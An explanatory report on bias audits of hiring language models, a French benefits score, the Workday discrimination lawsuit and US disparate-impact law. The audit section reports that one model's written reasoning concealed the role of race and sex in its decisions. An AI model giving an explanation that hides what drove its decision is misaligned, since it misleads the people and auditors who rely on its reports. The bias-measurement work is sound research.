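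Defenders of testing reply that withholding the data doesn't stop a model from discriminating through proxies, and only makes the discrimination harder to prove. An agency could also ask only a random sample of recipients for their ethnicity, keep the answers apart from benefit files and have a separate team compare error rates. In a sample of 12,000, a minority making up 2% of recipients would have about 240 members. If 18% of them had an overpayment, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the test could reveal a large gap but not a small one. Smaller minorities would need a larger sample, which strengthens the privacy objection for those groups.

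Article 4a permits testing but does not itself require it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems include examining training data for bias, and these systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The duties were due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. It is debatable whether these duties will bind Cnaf, because its score selects people for checks without deciding what they are owed, and a fixed logistic regression is a borderline case under the Act's definition of AI. Equality law and the GDPR apply to the score either way.

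## Experiments on language models that screen job applicants

Amazon began building software to rank job applicants in 2014 and abandoned it by early 2017. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project based on the accounts of five people who knew about it. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and the tool gave each applicant one to five stars. The team trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

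The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers neutralised those terms but could not rule out that the models would find other proxies for sex. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

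Employers can now screen résumés with a general-purpose language model instead of training their own. Outsiders can rarely test commercial screening products, such as the Workday product at issue in a US discrimination case, but they can test the language models directly.

### The paired-résumé experiment

Researchers adapted their main method from studies of human employers. They make two copies of a résumé, change the name or another cue on one, and compare the responses. In a 2004 experiment with employers in Boston and Chicago, fictitious applicants with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

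In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this experiment on fourteen language models. They gave each model a real job advert and a candidate profile, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, returned "yes" for only the white-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. Both candidates got the same answer in all other pairs, so the callback rate was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, higher for white-named candidates.

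A researcher can run the same model on both versions of an application and see which individual decisions depended on the name. This is hardly possible with a human recruiter, who would remember the first version.

The method also has limits. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a gap between two names may partly reflect class. Researchers also learn only about the cues they vary. Swapping first names might have revealed nothing wrong with Amazon's tool, whose known faults concerned colleges and word choice. In a real applicant pool, qualifications also differ between groups, so *PopResume* (2026) proposes an audit that separates gaps due to job-related qualifications from gaps that arise through proxies.

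Comparing two names can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés with no name as a control. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either.

The form of the question also affects the measured bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine models to choose between two résumés. When the models had to pick one, they mostly chose whichever came first, and minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared.

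Easy decisions can hide a bias. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every candidate, which left no gap to measure. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, therefore includes a hiring test with a borderline candidate, for whom scores of 3 and 4 out of 5 are both defensible. If a model regularly gives 3 to one group and 4 to another, the difference is probably due to the name.

### Two studies with opposite results

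*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a preference for white and male names, while *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a preference for Black and female candidates.

| | Wilson and Caliskan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three embedding models based on Mistral-7B | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller open models |
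| Task | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Say whether to interview a candidate |
| Material | 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations | 111 information-technology résumés, with details of a real company |
| Measure | Share of tests with a statistically significant preference | Gap in interview rates |
| Result | White names preferred in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6%; male names in 51.9%, female names in 11.1% | Black and female candidates preferred by up to 12 percentage points |

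An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers. For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10% of résumés whose lists were most similar to the description's and counted the names in each group. Their figure of 85.1% is the share of tests in which white names were selected more often than chance would explain, whether the difference was large or small. It is not the share of places that went to white applicants. Black men did worst, with white men preferred to them in every test.

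Karvonen and Marks first used a simple prompt with an instruction not to discriminate and found racial gaps of under two points in four open models. They then added Meta's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The commercial models' gaps disappeared when they had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates.

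The researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description, since these might have explained the preference, but the gaps stayed about the same. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but never mentioned either as a reason.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they chose equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names preferred in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding largely to how common the names were. A real applicant with an unusual name would still be at a disadvantage, and the first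 set of names was closer to what an employer would receive.

The type and age of the models probably matter too. Embedding models measure how similar texts are. Developers train chat models further to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.1 points and male names by 1.9. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

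Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no detectable gap by race or sex. But the researchers did not test the effect of training, and they based their claim about older models only on GPT-3.5-turbo. Wilson and Caliskan's results fit the pattern, since Mistral-7B also dates from 2023.

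A preference for women or Black candidates is still unequal treatment by sex or race. It also makes audits harder to plan, because employers cannot assume they know which group a model will disadvantage.

### Results for salaries, age, disability and religion

The preference for women extends beyond American résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Serena A. (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, and all five favoured women.

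Salary estimates can favour men even when callbacks favour women. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, whereas a DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' audit had favoured women for callbacks by 2.1 points. The two studies may have used different versions, but an employer that tests only who gets an interview could miss a gap in pay.

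The men's and women's résumés differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", which an employer might consider relevant. Keita and colleagues therefore used the same wording for both sexes on 300 résumés. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the role of the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four in the role of the senior expert.

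There is less evidence on other characteristics. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it mentioned disability-related awards, although an award should count in an applicant's favour. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes disability bias in hiring software as underexamined. It also cites research showing that software that analyses video interviews gave a candidate a different personality score when the candidate wore a headscarf, a proxy for religion.

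*BiasLab* (2026) tested for age bias by asking ten models to rate statements about whether organisations gain more from hiring younger or older workers. Nine leaned towards older workers. This is weak evidence about how the models would treat older applicants, because a model's response to a general statement may differ from its decisions about individual résumés.

### Why telling a model to ignore race is unreliable

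The easiest correction is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks found that this worked in simple prompts but failed when they added details about the company. Serena A. found that an instruction to be neutral about gender made no meaningful difference.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested such instructions against a stricter standard. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, to GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Each decision came in eight versions, one for each combination of two sexes and four races, and in a "blind" version that mentioned neither sex nor race. They measured how far each model's answers to the eight versions were from its own answer to the blind one.

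The table gives the average distance in log odds. On this scale, a distance of 1.34 is the gap between a 50% chance of "yes" and a chance of either 79% or 21%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

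Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three reduced some of the average gaps between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted version, the average gaps were no longer statistically significant, though individual answers were still far from the blind ones. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when asked to answer as if it didn't know the person's sex. An auditor who looked only at averages across many decisions could miss reversals like this.

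An instruction to ignore a person's race leaves the race in the text that the model processes. To follow the instruction, the model has to estimate what it would have answered without that information, and it does this badly. People have similar trouble judging what they would have thought before they learned a fact, which is known as hindsight bias.

### Removing the internal directions for race and sex

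Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A characteristic such as race often corresponds to a direction in these lists, a combination of numbers that tends to be higher for one group than for another. The researchers corrected for race in four steps, which they repeated for sex.

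1. Run the model on texts about Black people and texts about white people, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its usual variation. Scale the result to length one. This gives the direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation *v* to the midpoint along that direction:

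v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of the activation along *u*. Suppose the group averages are at 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5 and one at 3 moves forward by 1, so both end up at 4. Nothing changes in directions at right angles to *u*.

The correction typically reduced the gaps to under one percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only cue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which deleting names would not have removed. Without the correction, the models had favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

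The side effects were mostly small. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma-3. The researchers set the position to the midpoint because setting it to zero had severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

To use this method, an employer needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to models such as GPT-4o do not normally provide. Karvonen and Marks tested the method only on open models, and only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. Their prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, so the results may not carry over fully to real hiring.

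### Letting a model consult a blind copy

Christian and Mazor's method, called self-blinding, needs no access to a model's internals. They gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The model rewrites the case without race or sex and sends it to the copy. The copy has no access to the original conversation, so it answers using only the redacted case. The first model then receives this answer and makes the final decision.

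The models did not do this reliably by themselves. When told to ignore race and sex, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used the tool. After being told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or sex in its messages to the copy, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of the messages. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78%.

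The researchers tested the rest of the procedure by supplying correctly redacted cases and the copy's answers. Both models nearly always followed those answers. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any racial group or either sex. Because the researchers did the redaction themselves, this result does not show that an employer could leave the whole process to the model.

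Self-blinding leaves a record that lets an auditor read what the model sent to the copy and see whether it overruled the copy's answer. This is useful because models' own explanations can conceal the effect of race, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

Résumés are harder to redact than short scenarios. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés that all declared English as the only language and differed only in a passage on community activities and interests. Models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, and 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the cues were faint. Yet ethnicity changed suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so a model that can infer a characteristic does not necessarily act on it. Redaction can also cause practical problems. Serena A. found that GPT-4o refused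 42% of requests after the résumés went through a privacy filter.

### Flaws in a widely used test dataset

Christian and Mazor based their 65 decisions on a dataset that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. Its 9,450 prompts cover every combination of 70 decisions, three genders, five races and nine ages. Versions of the same decision should differ only in those characteristics, but the language model that wrote them often changed other details too.

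Christian and Mazor compared sets of prompts that should have differed only in race. In 91% of the sets, the wording also differed in other ways. In prompts about a decision on joining the military, a 60-year-old white woman was described as "elderly" and a 60-year-old Black woman as "young". In prompts about a film award, the version for a 30-year-old white man had no typing errors, while the version for a Native American woman of the same age had five. A difference in a model's answers could therefore come from the wording of the prompts rather than from the model.

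Some decisions made little sense, such as one about a retired schoolteacher aged 20. In two others, "yes" was the worse outcome for the person, although the dataset always scores it as the better one. Christian and Mazor dropped five decisions, left out age and wrote a fixed template for each of the rest, so that only race, sex and the related grammar could change.

Karvonen and Marks used Tamkin and colleagues' data to find their directions for race and sex, so those directions may reflect some of these accidental differences. But they measured the reduction in bias on real résumés with controlled changes, so the flaws in the data do not undermine that result.

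### How biased advice affects human reviewers

Many employers rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. By one 2024 estimate, only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard on 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two men from one other racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

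Participants made their first choice without advice, then saw recommendations designed to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real models. These are the results for high-status jobs.

| Advice | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
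| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People were even-handed without advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, and when it was severely biased, they resisted only slightly. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and even people who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it in some conditions.

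Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, such as Black candidates for high-status posts. The specific comparisons were not statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports using such tests as training.

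Because four of the candidates were about equally good, participants could follow the advice without choosing anyone worse. They might have resisted more if it had favoured weaker candidates. But a biased recommendation is also hardest to notice when qualified applicants are closely matched. A recruiter who checks each recommended person will find that they can do the job, but will not see that equally good people from another group are repeatedly passed over.

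An employer can detect that pattern only by comparing selection rates over many decisions, ideally before recruiters see the recommendations. It could also ask recruiters to record their own choices first. This might help, since people in the experiment chose even-handedly when they had no advice, but the experiment did not test whether they would keep those choices after seeing the software's recommendations.

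## The Workday lawsuit and the US dispute over unequal outcomes

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its hiring tools screened him out because he is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression. More than 15,000 people have since joined the part of his case that concerns age. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The rulings so far deal with preliminary questions, such as whether a software company can be liable for rejections by the employers that use its product.

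The case depends mainly on disparate impact, the nearest US equivalent of indirect discrimination. In May 2026 Colorado repealed a law that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by their algorithms. A month later the Justice Department declared the main federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional.

### Mobley's allegations

Employers use Workday's software to collect job applications, and some turn on features that compare applicants with the job. Mobley says he has applied for over 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and got none of them. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his claims. By his account, Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job with the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for the company.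 He applied to another company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected 55 minutes later.

Mobley's résumé listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995. He argues that software could infer his race and age from these. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on them.

When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether the claim is plausible. Judge Lin thought that so many rejections, from employers in many industries and sometimes in the middle of the night, made it plausible that the software was at fault. The same rejections would be weak evidence at a trial, because if every applicant had a 2% chance of success with each application, about one in eight would fail 100 times in a row.

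### Workday as the employers' agent

Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. His amended complaint added the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent.

Lin accepted this theory in July 2024. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and other courts had held outside companies liable when an employer handed them a traditional function such as hiring. She reasoned that if an employer uses a spreadsheet program to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the program's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

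At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the programming to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable.

The judge allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew of its tools' unequal effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about such effects is not the same as intending them.

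The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. It cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

### The 2025 order on older applicants

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim as a collective action, which includes only people who choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California covers applicants if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them. The software must also have either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

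Workday objected that it doesn't recommend applicants. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advert and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a "low" result could count as denying a recommendation, but left the parties to work out exactly what would count.

Workday also argued that applicants' qualifications and employers' settings varied too much for a joint case, and that 1.1 billion applications had ended in rejection during the period. Lin replied that all the applicants' claims raise the same question of whether the system puts older people at a disadvantage. To get a court order stopping the practice, an applicant need only show that they competed on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job. Qualifications could matter later, when the court considers individual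 damages.

The order was preliminary, and its only direct effect was to allow notices to potential members. Workday could still challenge the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

### The rulings of 2026 and Workday's defence

In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets only existing employees bring disparate-impact claims, as two appeals courts had held, HR Dive reports. The court ruled against the company in March. In July it refused to let Workday appeal that point before the case ended, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

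By the time Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss, on 22 June 2026, other named plaintiffs had joined Mobley and added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, so applicants from other states can rely on California law too.

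Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has had asthma and cancer. Hughes alleges that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery, which would act as proxies for disability. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck the argument that Workday was liable for screening applicants for its own jobs. She did not rule on the merits of either because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

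The plaintiffs have asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age collective. In its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a software vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

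| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, if the employer has delegated a function such as screening applicants |
| Did employers delegate screening to Workday? | Alleged, and Workday denies it |
| Did the AI score the people in the age collective? | Alleged, and Workday says there is no evidence for most of them |
| Do the tools put protected groups at a disadvantage? | Alleged, with no finding either way |
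| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claim dismissed, though Mobley may ask to revive it if he finds evidence |

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The Supreme Court created disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held both unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote the concept into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

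The test has three steps. Suppose an employer interviews everyone whose match score is above a threshold, and 60 of 100 white applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants score above it. The score deducts points for living far from the office.

1. **The applicants show that a specific practice causes the disparity.** They cannot rely on the make-up of the workforce alone. Here they would have to trace the gap to the score or to its deduction for distance.
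2. **The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.** It might produce records showing that people with higher scores stay longer. Employers have such records only for the people they hired, so this evidence suffers from selective labels.
3. **The applicants show that there was a less discriminatory alternative.** They might find that a score without the deduction predicts length of service equally well and selects 58 white and 50 Black applicants. If the employer refuses to adopt it, the applicants win.

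The steps resemble the European test of justification that applies in the French benefits case, except that the applicants, not the employer, have the burden of proof on less discriminatory alternatives. Age claims follow different rules after the first step. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it need not adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

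### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, include a rule of thumb for the size of a disparity. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. This rule is a loose version of statistical parity.

In the example, the selection rates are 60% and 36%. Dividing 36 by 60 gives 0.6, which is below 0.8. The employer would have needed to select at least 48 Black applicants to meet the rule.

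| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio | Result under the rule | How often chance alone gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 | Adverse impact | About once in 1,000 times |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Adverse impact | About twice in three times |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.83 | No adverse impact | Practically never |

The second row shows the problem with small samples. If the employer had selected one more person from group B, the ratio would have been 0.83, which meets the rule. Even a fair process that gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection would break the rule 56% of the time with ten applicants in each group, about 11% of the time with 100, and almost never with 1,000.

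In large samples, the rule can miss a real difference, as in the third row. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, or whether chance could plausibly explain the gap.

The result also depends on whether the comparison uses pass rates or rejection rates. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, well within the four-fifths rule. But the second group's rejection rate is 8%, four times the first group's 2%.

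### What it takes to prove bias in a private score

Applicants can read a diploma requirement, but they can't see a company's scoring model. To satisfy the first step against Workday, the plaintiffs need to know which employers turned on each feature, each applicant's score and protected characteristics, and whether the employer saw the score.

In 2025 Workday's lawyers told the court that the company could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, an applicant's match score. But Workday now says that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age, so their expert didn't analyse it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Bot Mutiny. Lin had suggested estimating age from graduation years, but this would misclassify people who studied late.

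The plaintiffs also asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that a magistrate judge refused the request in May 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results in their work. Protecting such tests may encourage companies to look for bias, but it also means a company can know more about its product's bias than a court does.

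Workday argues that the plaintiffs' own statements undermine their case. The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But one would expect almost the same outcomes whether the features made a large difference to older applicants' chances or none.

Suppose that employers without the feature interview 5% of all applicants, and those with it interview 5% of younger applicants and 3% of older ones. An older person who made 100 applications would expect 95 to fail without the feature and 97 with it, a difference few people would notice. But with 3,000 applicants in each age group, employers using the feature would interview 150 younger people and 90 older ones, a gap that chance would produce about once in 10,000 times. Workday could still argue that the employers which enabled the feature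 had always favoured younger people. The plaintiffs would therefore need to compare the same employers before and after they switched it on, or applicants of similar ability with different scores.

If the court gave the plaintiffs access to the scoring software, they could test it with paired résumés, as in the hiring experiments. These tests would show whether a cue such as a graduation year changes the score, but not how much recruiters rely on it.

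The second step requires comparing scores with how well people did their jobs, and the third requires testing a modified score in the same way. Only the vendor and its customers can easily do this. The law makes the defendant responsible for the second step, but at the third step applicants must find an alternative to a model they may never have seen.

### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's interpretation of disparate-impact liability was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's interpretation, including the 1978 guidelines, is unconstitutional.

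The office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not treat people differently by race except in very narrow circumstances, and it may not push private employers to do so. But almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, and an employer that faces liability for unequal results alone will be tempted to even out the numbers by considering race. The office concludes that the guidelines make the government responsible for racial discrimination by employers.

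The office stops short of calling the disparate-impact section of Title VII itself unconstitutional. It reads the section as a way to uncover hidden intent, and draws on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that read a voting-rights law in a similar way. It sets three limits on liability:

- **A low bar for business necessity.** An employer need show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Only practices with no plausible link to the job can create liability.
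- **Strict proof of cause.** Applicants must show, from the first complaint onwards, that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- **An equally effective alternative.** Applicants must prove that another practice would have less disparate impact and serve the employer just as well, including on cost. If the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

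A match score would easily meet the first of these limits, because comparing an applicant's skills with a job advert is clearly related to the job. The other two would be hard to meet without access to the software and its data.

The first limit is in tension with *Griggs*. The office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down similar requirements in that case in 1971. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of deliberate discrimination, because the company had segregated its workforce by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

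The opinion doesn't bind the courts. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, although executive agencies customarily follow the office's opinions. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion also doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can then sue even if the agency declines to act.

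The opinion is less likely to affect the collective action against Workday over age discrimination, because the office expressly set age claims aside. The Constitution restricts unequal treatment by age much less than by race. On the race claims, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers to expect the Justice Department's arguments to come up in court. The opinion is part of a wider federal campaign that began with an executive order in April 2025 and also led to the repeal of the health department's rule on discriminatory effects.

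### Should liability require intent?

Software gives supporters of disparate impact a strong argument, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed for this reason. If the law required intent, a vendor could learn that its score rejects far more older applicants, know of an equally accurate score that doesn't, and legally leave the product unchanged, because knowledge alone would not count as intent. The three-step test addresses this situation by allowing a disparity that serves a real purpose but forbidding one that the employer could avoid while still serving that purpose.

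Discriminatory intent is also hard to prove when it exists. The trial court in *Griggs* found none, although the company had a history of racial segregation. AARP, an organisation for older people, has backed the use of disparate impact in the Workday case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

The best objection is that the four-fifths rule encourages employers to change how many people they interview from each group without improving how they judge anyone. In the earlier example, the employer could meet the rule by interviewing 12 more Black applicants or 15 fewer white ones. That might cost less than proving the score valid. The 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validation study, and even an employer with a good test may prefer not to defend it in court.

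The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

*Ricci* supports both sides. The city acted on race because it feared liability, but it lost the case, so employers know that discarding test results for this reason is also legally risky. Title VII also forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race. Employers do have an incentive to select by race, but they can be held liable for acting on it, and the Office of Legal Counsel gives no figures on how many do.

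It is less clear whether an employer may change a neutral rule because of its racial effect. If the employer drops the deduction for distance, everyone still faces the same rule. But the office considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The office also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative as a sign of intent to discriminate. An employer that finds such an alternative would struggle to know whether adopting or rejecting it was safer. Developers would also have reason to doubt whether they may lawfully continue their ordinary practice of testing several models and choosing the least biased of those that work equally well.

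The Office of Legal Counsel itself argues that white people and men can bring disparate impact claims on the same terms as anyone else. Several recent language models favoured Black and female candidates in experiments, and a white man rejected by such a model would probably also lack evidence of intent.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to make companies look for discrimination before anyone sued. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 205, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. Companies using these systems for decisions such as hiring would have needed a risk management programme and annual impact assessments.

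The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged it in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (CBS News, 2026).

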